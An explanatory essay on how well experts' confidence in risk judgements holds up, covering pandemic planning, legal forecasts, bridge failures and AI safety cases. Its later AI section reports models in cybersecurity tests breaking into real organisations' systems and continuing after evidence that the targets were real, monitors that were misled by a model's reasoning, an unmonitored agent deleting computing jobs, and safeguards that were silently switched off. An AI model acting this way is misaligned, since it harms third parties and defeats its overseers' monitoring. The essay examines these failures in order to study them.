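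Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted officials to write down everything the plan depended on. The swine flu plan assumed that one dose per person would be enough and that Congress would not need to pass a law on who paid for injuries, and both assumptions caused trouble. *Reflections* recommends using probabilities to argue about each part of such a decision, but predicts that doctors will resist. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud that they had refused to give the politicians a number. For experts like them, Alexander's question was the best substitute, because they could answer it without stating odds.

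### What is a reasonable worst-case scenario?

British planners put numbers on a possible pandemic using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible case chosen as the basis for emergency planning. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, describes how officials built these scenarios for the national risk assessment. They grouped similar risks and chose one scenario to represent each group. That scenario had to be typical enough of the group's consequences to be useful. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. They then described how each emergency would unfold and estimated its likelihood and effects.

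For pandemic flu, planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die. In a population of 67 million, that means 33.5 million ill and 837,500 dead. Between 1% and 4% of the sick, or 335,000 to 1.34 million people, would need hospital care. The 2011 national strategy aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, with perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks.

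These figures describe what planners wanted the country to be able to handle. Officials said they were not predictions, but they are easy to misread that way. In 2018, a briefing for the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, based on three in the twentieth century, and gave 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case. Multiplying the two gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year, which is about eight times too high because it treats every pandemic as the worst case. The 3% is the chance of any flu pandemic, mild or severe. Hallett's figures for the UK are about 228,000 deaths for the pandemic that began in 1918, 5,000 for 1957 and 37,500 for 1968. Their average is about 90,000, which at 3% a year gives 2,700 deaths a year.

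Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, had already warned that people might take such scenarios as predictions. The scenarios are still useful for deciding how many hospital beds or doses of medicine to have ready, since a country that can handle 800,000 deaths can presumably handle 80,000 from the same disease. But a different disease may require different preparations.

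### What did the Covid-19 Inquiry find?

The risk assessments had a second scenario, for new infectious diseases other than flu. In both 2014 and 2019, it assumed 2,000 cases and 200 deaths. Officials had based it on the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to several countries before health workers contained it. The flu scenario in the 2019 assessment assumed 820,000 deaths. No scenario fell between these two death tolls, and nobody had planned for a pandemic of anything but flu. Hallett concluded that Covid-19 fell into this gap.

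The experts who advised on the smaller scenario called an outbreak on that scale likely, but warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The health department then based its planning on that scenario, and the warning had no effect. From 2008 to 2019, the risk assessments also repeatedly stated that the department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but never received one, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

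Hallett also criticises the government for planning more for coping with deaths than for preventing them. The flu scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, because officials could not predict how well they would work against an unknown virus. That is a reasonable first step, since planners can't judge what a measure would achieve until they know what would happen without it. But the 2011 strategy treated the virus's spread as almost inevitable and concentrated on managing the consequences. It did not cover how to suppress an outbreak, so nobody worked out in advance what mass contact tracing would require or what damage a lockdown would do. Hancock called this a "flawed doctrine" and thought it a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong virus. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought it sensible to have a plan for when all else fails.

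When Covid-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy. Hallett found that it was never properly tested, so the pandemic is only a partial verdict on it. The pandemic showed that planners had prepared for the wrong disease and that ministers did not trust the plan when they needed it, but not how many people would have died if ministers had followed it.

Many witnesses blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. They included a former prime minister, a former chancellor, a former health secretary and Whitty. Jenny Harries, the head of the UK's health security agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, the Inquiry's expert on public health structures, rejected the idea. Hallett accepted it as part of the explanation, but noted that the word describes an outcome without explaining how it comes about. It is also convenient for people who were in charge,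 since it spreads the blame. Some of the failures had simpler causes. Colleagues of the government's chief scientific adviser heard his dissenting view and did not act on it. He had urged more attention to prevention in 2013 and twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

### Can planners prepare for more than one disease?

Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach. She argued that no government can plan for everything and that her unit lacked the staff to work through many pandemic scenarios. The system was meant to identify what the country would need in an emergency and then adapt it to whatever happened. Experts across the Western world agreed that flu was the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is.

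Hammond was right about the workload, since four routes of infection, five levels of severity and three speeds of spread would already make 60 scenarios. But planners need only a few, chosen to make different demands so that they learn something new from each. For example, a scenario with a slower, more containable virus gives them a reason to build a large contact-tracing system, while a flu scenario that assumes unstoppable spread doesn't.

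Hallett recommended replacing the single scenario with a wider range, and assessing prevention as well as consequences. The strategy could then have set out responses to diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01% to 10% of the people who catch them. The Center for Outbreak Response Innovation, for example, used several scenarios in its *HPAI A(H5) Scenario-Based Human Health Risk Assessment for the United States* (2026), which considers the danger from bird flu now and in possible future situations.

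She also called for red teams, groups from outside government, to check plans regularly for flaws. She said they should include people who know little about the subject but are good at critical thinking. This may help less than she hopes. Groups with some features of red teams had already worked on the 2014, 2016 and 2019 risk assessments, and the single pandemic scenario remained in all three. Hallett notes that at least one group had a narrow brief and little say in what it examined. Outsiders who can question only the details of a scenario are unlikely to ask why there is only one scenario.

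Her other main proposal was a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six. An exercise can show that a decision that looks acceptable on paper is unacceptable in practice. In Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country to save more lives overall. He refused, and officials had to write new rules for such decisions. But organisers choose the disease for an exercise, so although Cygnus could show that part of the flu plan was unworkable, it could not show that flu was the wrong disease to rehearse.

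The government had begun to change its approach before Hallett reported. Its 2022 risk assessment used more general pandemic scenarios, which she welcomed as a work in progress. The government formally responded to her report in January 2025 and that autumn held Exercise Pegasus, a national exercise involving an imaginary disease other than influenza.

### How does the CDC score a flu virus?

Planners can also watch particular viruses and judge which is most worrying. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does this with its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool. CIDRAP's *CDC pandemic review of US H5N1 virus on par with earlier assessments* explains that the tool is used to assess how likely an animal flu virus is to become able to spread easily between people (emergence) and how it would affect public health if it did (impact).

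Experts score the virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria. Four are about the virus: its genetic variation, how well it binds to human cells, how it spreads between laboratory animals, and whether antiviral drugs work against it. Three are about people: how much immunity they have, how severe the illness is, and how closely the virus matches existing candidate vaccines. The other three are how widely the virus occurs in animals, which species it infects, and how many human cases there have been.

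Each question has its own ranking of the ten criteria, and a criterion's weight depends on its rank. The weight of the criterion in place i is

w = (1/10) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/10)

This gives the first criterion a weight of 0.293, the second 0.193 and the last only 0.010. The virus's score for each question is the weighted average of its scores on the criteria. Human infections rank first for emergence, and severity of illness ranks first for impact. If new evidence led the experts to raise the severity score from 5 to 8, the impact score would rise by 3 × 0.293, or about 0.9 points. The emergence score would barely change, because severity ranks near the bottom for emergence. The tool therefore scores emergence and impact separately, whereas Mathews merged them in 1976.

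CDC (2024) used the tool on an H5N1 bird flu virus from a human case in Texas and rated it "moderate" for both emergence and impact. *CDC raises bird flu risk assessment*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a score of 5.79 for pandemic potential, within a moderate band of 4.0 to 7.9, and describes the result as a slight increase. But CDC (2024) judged the risk to be much the same as for two earlier H5N1 viruses, because the new virus scored slightly higher on some criteria and slightly lower on others, and the ranges of acceptable scores overlapped. In May 2025, CDC (2025) published moderate scores for two more H5N1 viruses, which represented the main groups then circulating in American animals.

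CDC states that its tool does not predict pandemics, so a score of 5.79 does not mean a 58% chance of one. Nobody can check the tool's calibration, because no later event could confirm or refute a score. The tool is better for comparing viruses and showing which piece of evidence changed a rating. In both 2024 and 2025, CDC reported that the results validated the government's response to the outbreak. Any score from 4.0 to 7.9 would have been rated moderate and supported the same conclusion. Alexander would presumably have asked what score would have changed the response.

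### What do "likely" and "high confidence" mean?

A separate CDC assessment, *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025), rated the current risk from H5N1 as low for the general public and moderate to high for people in contact with infected animals, with "moderate confidence" in the assessment. Confidence here describes the quality of the evidence behind a rating and how easily new evidence might change it. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A virologist might also give a 50% chance that a new virus spreads through the air, but with low confidence, because one good experiment could move the figure to 5% or 95%.

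British scientific advisers used both kinds of statement during Covid-19. In December 2020, NERVTAG, the government's expert group on new respiratory viruses, had "moderate confidence" that a new variant, later called Alpha, spread substantially more easily than others. Three days later, with more data, it had "high confidence". For probabilities, advisers could use British intelligence analysts' scale, which assigns each phrase a range of probabilities.

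| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the scale's ranges discourage arguments over whether a chance is 36% or 37%. In January 2021, NERVTAG judged it a "realistic possibility" that Alpha was also more deadly than earlier variants, and in February it changed this to "likely". A reader with the scale can see that the estimate had crossed 50%. Someone without it might have thought "realistic possibility" meant 10%, or that it was a polite way of saying yes.

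Fixed ranges also let outsiders check the advisers' calibration, which Sencer's "strong possibility" did not. But they do not show whether the advisers agreed. If half a committee thinks a claim is 80% likely and the other half 10%, the average is 45%, a "realistic possibility", which is nobody's view. Whitty thought it unhelpful to make ministers choose between competing scientific opinions during an emergency. Hallett replied that there is time for this before an emergency, when ministers should ask their advisers to "tell me about the debate". She also found that advisers still have no single standard for expressing uncertainty to ministers and the public.

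A probability is also incomplete without a time period. Hallett cites a 2021 government review that forecast that outbreaks would become more frequent up to 2030 and called another novel pandemic a "realistic possibility". On the intelligence scale, that phrase means a chance of about 45%. If that chance covers the ten years to 2030, the risk is about 6% a year, twice the figure in Hancock's briefing. If it covers 25 years, the risk is a little over 2% a year.

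## How often have confident judgements in these fields proved right?

Anyone can check a forecast that gives a probability and a deadline, if it was written down. Lawyers make such forecasts all the time, because clients deciding whether to settle need to know their chance of winning. The outcome is often known within a year.

### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), asked lawyers in 44 American states to choose a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers telephoned after the expected trial date to learn the outcome. They finished with 481 cases, 70% of them civil.

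On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of success and succeeded in 57% of cases. Those who put their chances at 45% or less were too pessimistic, giving an average of 27% but succeeding in 48% of cases. Those who said between 46% and 65% were about right. Above 65%, the lawyers were overconfident, and the gap generally grew with their confidence. In civil cases, those who gave themselves more than a 75% chance averaged 81% and succeeded in 63%.

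More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Those with more than ten years in practice forecast a 63% chance of success on average and succeeded 55% of the time, while those with less experience forecast 65% and succeeded 57% of the time. The researchers also asked some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability, which had reduced overconfidence in earlier experiments with general-knowledge questions. Eighteen lawyers declined to give any reasons. The average forecast was 64.3% with or without the list.

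One explanation for why lawyers gained little from experience is that they misremember their original goals. When the researchers called back, they asked whether the lawyer had reached the goal but didn't explicitly repeat it.

| Lawyer's client | Average forecast | Reached the original goal | Said afterwards that they had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% | 70% |
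| Prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defendant | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All | 64% | 57% | 66% |

The lawyers had been slightly underconfident, by their own later accounts. Two thirds of those who missed their goal were still pleased with the result. A lawyer who learns from such memories could practise for thirty years without noticing any overconfidence.

The study has important limitations. Of the 859 lawyers who gave forecasts, 331 had cases still awaiting trial when the study ended, and those cases may have been harder than the rest. Each lawyer made only one forecast, so the results describe the group and can't show which lawyers were well calibrated. The lawyers could also affect the outcomes they were forecasting, since 59% of the cases ended in settlements they helped negotiate.

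### Do judges and scholars do better?

Judges rarely attach a probability to a ruling, so researchers have had to test their confidence less directly. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) surveyed 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle preliminary matters and some trials, at a conference. They asked the judges to compare how often higher courts had overturned their decisions with the rate for the other judges there. About 56% placed themselves in the quarter with the lowest reversal rates, and 88% in the better half.

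At least some of the judges must have ranked themselves too high, unless many were tied. Ties are possible, because higher courts seldom overturn magistrate judges and several may never have been reversed. The judges also had little information about one another. They were comparing themselves with colleagues, and a judge who ranks too high in that comparison might still be realistic about a particular ruling. But a judge who expects fewer reversals than almost everyone else has little reason to look for mistakes, and the confident style of judicial opinions won't prompt anyone else to look either.

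For *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), Ruger, Kim and colleagues asked legal specialists to predict the Supreme Court's decisions in its 2002 term before the justices heard argument. They compared these predictions with those of a statistical model that used six simple facts about each case, such as which appeals court had decided it and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and none of the legal arguments. The model correctly predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse in 75% of 68 cases, while the specialists were right in 59% of their predictions.

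The specialists predicted individual justices' votes about as well as the model did, getting about 68% right against its 67%. They did worse on case outcomes because the model was better at predicting the justices near the centre, whose votes decided close cases. The specialists also seem to have given too little weight to how often the Court reverses. In recent decades it has reversed roughly two thirds of the decisions it has reviewed, so guessing "reverse" every time would probably have predicted more outcomes correctly than they did.

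A single term is a small sample. The same nine justices had also been sitting together since 1994, so the model could learn from more than 600 of their earlier decisions, an advantage it would not have had with a newly appointed court. The contest measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether the specialists were well calibrated. A specialist who said "affirm" might have been 55% or 95% sure.

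### Why reversal rates are not error rates

The share of rulings that higher courts reverse doesn't show how often judges are wrong, because people consider their chances of winning when they choose which rulings to appeal.

Suppose trial judges get 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. Appeals are expensive and lawyers advise against hopeless ones, so the losing parties appeal 40% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. The appellate court then hears 20 wrong decisions and 95 right ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 17% of the cases it hears, more than three times the true error rate of 5%. The other 30 wrong decisions are never appealed. If losing parties brought fewer hopeless appeals, the reversal rate would rise even if the trial judges made no more mistakes.

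Even before any appeal, the disputes that reach a courtroom include a disproportionate number of close ones, because parties tend to settle when both sides can see who would win. The Supreme Court then mostly picks contested questions, so its high reversal rate is a very poor estimate of how often American judges are wrong.

DNA testing gives a verdict that doesn't depend on another judge's opinion. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examined the cases of the first 200 people cleared by DNA tests after being convicted in American courts. Among those whose appeals produced written decisions, 14% had won a reversal before the DNA evidence emerged, about the same rate as for comparable rape and murder convictions. For this group, appeals were no better at freeing people later shown to be innocent than at freeing anyone else. Appellate courts defer on the facts, which makes this result less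 surprising.

*Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) estimates how often the most serious convictions are wrong. Lawyers and courts examine these cases intensely while an execution is possible, but much less once a prisoner's sentence is reduced to life. The researchers estimated that at least 4% of prisoners sentenced to death would eventually be cleared if all of them remained under threat of execution. If the true figure is close to that, these convictions are right about 96% of the time. Judges on average equate proof beyond reasonable doubt with 90% certainty, and 96% is consistent with that because 90% is a minimum that many cases exceed. But 96% is still well short of the certainty with which courts usually describe guilt.

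### Bridges fall for reasons outside the calculation

Structural engineers state their confidence much more precisely, and there are enough structures to check it. American designers aim for a reliability index of 3.5 over a new highway bridge's 75-year life, which for a girder corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300. Cook, Barr and Halling (2015), in *Bridge Failure Rate*, estimated that about one American bridge in 4,700 fails every year. Bridges therefore fail about as often in one year as the nominal figure for a girder allows in 75.

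The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. The nominal figure describes one girder, while the observed figure counts failures of whole bridges, some of them partial. Many of the bridges in use were also designed under older rules that allowed weaker girders, and some have deteriorated. Better statistics on steel and traffic would not close the gap, because most failures have causes that calculations of girder strength leave out. *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (Wardhana and Hadipriono, 2003) covers 503 failures between 1989 and 2000. Floods and scour, which is the washing away of the riverbed around a bridge's foundations, accounted for just over half. Collisions with ships and trucks were another common cause.

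Human error is the other large omission. In *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems bei Bauwerken*, a report from the technical university in Zurich, Matousek and Schneider (1976) studied about 800 cases of structural damage and attributed most of them to people's mistakes. They thought that about a third of the errors would have been caught if the next person to handle the work had read the documents carefully, and about half if there had been extra checks.

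Such surveys probably overstate the share of failures caused by mistakes somewhat, because insurers and investigators compile the cases, and after a collapse an investigator can nearly always find something that somebody should have done differently. Even a rough share shows how far the nominal failure rates might be from the real ones. If mistakes cause 80% of failures, the real failure rate is five times what a perfect calculation of loads and strengths would give, and ten times if they cause 90%.

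Bridges are still safe by ordinary standards, since 4,699 out of 4,700 get through the year. Engineers can tolerate a large error in the probability because it was so small to begin with, and because a single collapse, however terrible, is limited in scale. They also have other defences, such as inspections, that the index doesn't include. Someone who put the chance of a global catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and underestimated it by the same factor of about 70, would have accepted a chance of about 1 in 140.

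### How did the pandemic experts do?

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first *Global Health Security Index*, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The *Index* warned that no country was fully prepared. Within about a year, both countries had reported some of the highest Covid-19 death rates among large countries, and several early studies found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths per person.

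Well-prepared countries are better at counting deaths, so that result doesn't by itself make the Index worse than useless. If one country suffers 1,000 deaths per million people and records 90% of them, it reports 900. Another that suffers 2,000 and records 20% reports only 400, and looks more successful. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to the old.

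Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They replaced reported deaths with estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal period. To account for age, they compared each country's total with the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the same rate as in a reference country. After these adjustments, and controlling for national income, countries with higher scores on the index tended to have lower mortality.

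The reversal is plausible but not well established. The researchers found it using excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but could not reproduce it with those from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Index. In The Lancet, a different team, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, though countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Despite the pandemic's enormous scale, researchers could still disagree three years after it began about whether it had vindicated the Index.

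Numerical forecasts are easier to check. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 2,086 members of the public and 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, in April 2020. People answered four questions about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year, such as how many people in the UK would die, giving a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

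A well-calibrated expert's ranges should have contained three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, and their errors were mostly underestimates. Their median forecast for British deaths was about 30,000, but the official count reached about 75,000. The public did considerably worse, including the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test. Expertise therefore helped, but anyone relying on the experts' ranges should have made them much wider.

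The survey provides fewer independent verdicts than its size suggests. All 140 experts were forecasting the same pandemic, and someone who underestimated infections would probably underestimate deaths too. If the winter wave had been milder, many of the same ranges would have looked sensible. The study is therefore strong evidence that these experts were too sure in April 2020, but weaker evidence about how sure epidemiologists usually are. The Covid-19 Inquiry found that planning before the pandemic was also too narrow, but there the problem was that planners had settled on too few scenarios. Widening the range around a flu forecast would not have fixed that.

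### The filters that were not running

AI developers get few verdicts on their claims about catastrophe, but they do get verdicts on the smaller claims those depend on, such as the claim that a particular safeguard is switched on. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed two cases in which it had wrongly believed a safeguard was in place.

One involved classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic began releasing models with them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not block anything on the platforms where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

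The same fault also stopped the system from recording the classifiers' warnings, so anyone who checked those records would have found nothing alarming, just as if the classifiers had been working and the contractors harmless. The Next Web and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) both describe the gap at length, but neither explains how Anthropic discovered it. An outside tip that month exposed a different failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had used models without permission.

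Anthropic then had a model search the stored conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how many harmful conversations the model missed, which staff could not learn from reading the transcripts it flagged.

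Anthropic's February report had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low". In August, the company retroactively raised that rating to "low" because it had learned that the February assessment left out the contractor platforms. It added that the discovery had made it think other, similar problems were more likely to exist. thezvi drew the same inference, and thought the correction made "very low" harder to defend in the current report too.

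This was a sensible response to the error, because a gap that lasts eleven months is evidence about how well the company finds gaps, and not just about that gap.

### The tests that were not offline

The other missing safeguard was isolation from the internet. Anthropic tests how well its models can break into computers by giving them practice targets on a closed network. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left some of these networks connected to the internet without either company knowing. The models, which had been told they were offline, broke into the systems of real organisations.

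Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by 24 July had identified the three incidents it first reported. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. The search missed the fourth incident, from January.

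In September the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter objecting that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. The evidence mostly supports this objection. rud.is reports that Anthropic's routine monitoring sampled only 0.2% of the kind of traffic involved in the incidents. If a break-in involved ten suspicious steps, and each had a 0.2% chance of being sampled, a reviewer had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Once Anthropic decided to look, it found three of the incidents in a day, so it had mainly lacked a reason to search, rather than the means.

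These incidents are separate from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had given the model internet access on purpose, so nobody wrongly believed it was isolated.

Anthropic raised its overall misalignment rating to "low" after the disclosures, but the published rating did not show that people inside the company disagreed about it. Anthropic had asked one of its models to review the draft report using internal documents. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

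Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed, and had written in their reasoning, that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. Researchers had rerun parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unmistakable.

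Another reassuring detail from July turned out to be partly luck. The most recent of the three models had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When the researchers reran that incident from various points, the model kept attacking in most runs. Anthropic had rightly warned in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but it still drew some comfort from what amounted to a single trial.

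The incidents were also evidence against Anthropic's tests, because its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has now added one. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The improvement may be real, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the situation was simulated.

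Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. A developer would therefore have been wrong to count the model's reasoning and the monitor's judgement as two independent assurances.

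### What can these records say about very low risks?

The people in these studies were often too sure. Civil lawyers whose confidence averaged 81% were right 63% of the time, so they failed nearly twice as often as they expected. Bridges failed at about 70 times the nominal rate. There is no reason to expect either factor to hold for an AI developer that puts some danger at one in a thousand, so neither can be used to correct that estimate.

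The causes of the errors carry over better to AI safety claims. When the stated chance of failure is moderate, as in a lawsuit, someone can be badly wrong by weighing known considerations too favourably. When it is very small, the error is more likely to come from something the assessment left out, such as the riverbed under a bridge, a disease other than flu or a platform where the filters aren't running. More precise work on what the assessment already includes won't reveal the omission. Anthropic learned of a lapse in its tests through a competitor's misfortune. It learned of another when staff noticed that a large number of computing jobs were missing, which rud.is says had been deleted by an unmonitored agent, a model working on its own.

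A clean record would not show that such omissions are rare. Even 20 straight successes are weak evidence of a 99% success rate, and by the twentieth risk report a developer's models would have little in common with the models covered in the first.

The safeguard failures are more informative because there are many claims about safeguards and people can check them in days. But to calculate a failure rate, we would also need to know how many safeguards Anthropic believed were working. If it believed 200 were working and was wrong about two, its error rate was 1%. If it believed 20 were, its error rate was 10%. The accounts of the two failures don't give this total, or the number of other safeguards that anyone has checked.

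## Can confidence in an AI safety argument be put into numbers?

A claim that a filter is running is usually one small part of the argument that a model is safe. In a safety case, the developer sets out the whole argument so that others can check each part. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "deploying this model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk", and divides it into subclaims that together imply it. The developer keeps dividing these until evidence such as test results can support each one directly.

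Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through one branch of such an argument. They started from a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious cyber harm. In their branch, the developer claims that it would take at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. This depends on three smaller claims:

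- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

The times of one, five and one add up to seven only if nobody loses time between the steps. Barrett and colleagues wrote this down as a side claim, a statement of what must hold for a step in the argument to work. The third claim also has a side claim, because a successful emergency drill supports it only if the drill resembled a real emergency.

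A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. It may be evidence that a claim is false, such as an attack that went unnoticed for months. It may be a weakness in the evidence, such as incomplete records of the drill. Or it may be a gap between the evidence and the claim. For example, executives might hesitate to switch off a profitable model even if the drill went perfectly. The developer has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

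### What happens when claims share an assumption?

Suppose a main claim depends on five subclaims, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or 77%. To be 95% sure of the main claim, the developer would need to be about 99% sure of each subclaim.

But subclaims are often not independent. Most of the claims in Anthropic's August report, for example, depend on Claim 1, that its models can't reliably hide misconduct. Suppose five claims share an assumption that has a 4% chance of being false, and all five fail if it is. If the assumption is true, each claim still has an independent 1% chance of failing. Each claim is then about 95% likely to be true (0.96 × 0.99), as before, but the chance that all five are true is 0.96 × 0.99^5, or 91%.

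| What the main claim needs | Five independent claims | Five claims with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All five claims are true | 77% | 91% |
| At least one claim is true | 99.99997% | 96% |

Multiplying the confidences in the five claims is therefore too pessimistic when the argument needs all of them. When any one claim would be enough, as with five safeguards that could each stop an attack, treating the claims as independent is far too optimistic.

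If a safety argument depends on five claims and a developer is 95% confident in each, the developer can put limits on the chance that all five are true without knowing how the claims are connected. That chance is at least 75%, because the five 5% chances of being wrong add up to 25%. It is at most 95%, because all five claims can't be more likely to be true than any one of them.

### Asking a panel for probabilities

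To choose the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with assigned roles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points.

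The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated on them than the Metaculus forecasts. But it also gave less extreme probabilities, so it may have been well calibrated without being very useful, like the boiler inspector who says 75% about every boiler.

They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters from the template was to hold up. Seven got between 62% and 73%, although they covered problems as different as attacks that victims never disclose and evaluators who bias their tests under pressure. The eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning (a form of further training), got 19%. When the researchers ran the whole procedure ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they counted in the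 procedure's favour. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement may be little more informative than a single opinion.

### Why the numbers were hard to justify

Barrett and colleagues made up probabilities for the seven-day claim to show how confidence in the parts of an argument affects confidence in its conclusion. After allowing for doubts about the evidence, confidence was 48% in detection, 81% in revision and 56% in the shutdown. Multiplying these and allowing for possible delays between the steps gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts instead gave a lower limit of zero for that confidence.

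They also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the result. The branch has seven components (three pieces of evidence and four side claims), and the developer would need 99.3% confidence in each. The full safety case would have many more components, and for a catastrophic risk even 95% might be far too low.

Confidence of 99.3% seems hard to justify for some of these claims. One is that executives would shut down their own product within a day. Another is that monitoring will catch attacks of a kind nobody has seen, so the risk of missing one is hard to estimate. The components also affect one another. The same budget and staff may support all three steps, and a team that revises the safety case quickly leaves more time for the shutdown.

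The method also lowers the calculated confidence with each added claim, so a developer who writes down more of the argument's conditions gets a lower score than one who leaves them out. Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues applied, lets assessors correct for this by adjusting the score by hand, but the size of the adjustment is another judgement they must defend. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

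The exercise still improved the argument. Writing down the side claims exposed the assumption that no time would pass between steps. Thinking about the weight of evidence led the researchers to suggest two separate sources for detecting attacks: criminals' chat groups on the dark web and warnings that companies' security teams share. A second source is most useful if it picks up attacks the first misses.

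Even made-up numbers helped show which doubt to tackle first. Suppose refuting the defeater about detection would raise confidence in that evidence from 60% to 85%, while refuting the one about the shutdown drill would raise confidence in the drill from 80% to 90%. Refuting the first would increase the calculated confidence in the seven-day claim by 42%, and refuting the second would increase it by 12.5%. These percentages stay the same whatever probabilities the developer gives the other components, so the comparison can be useful even if nobody trusts the total.

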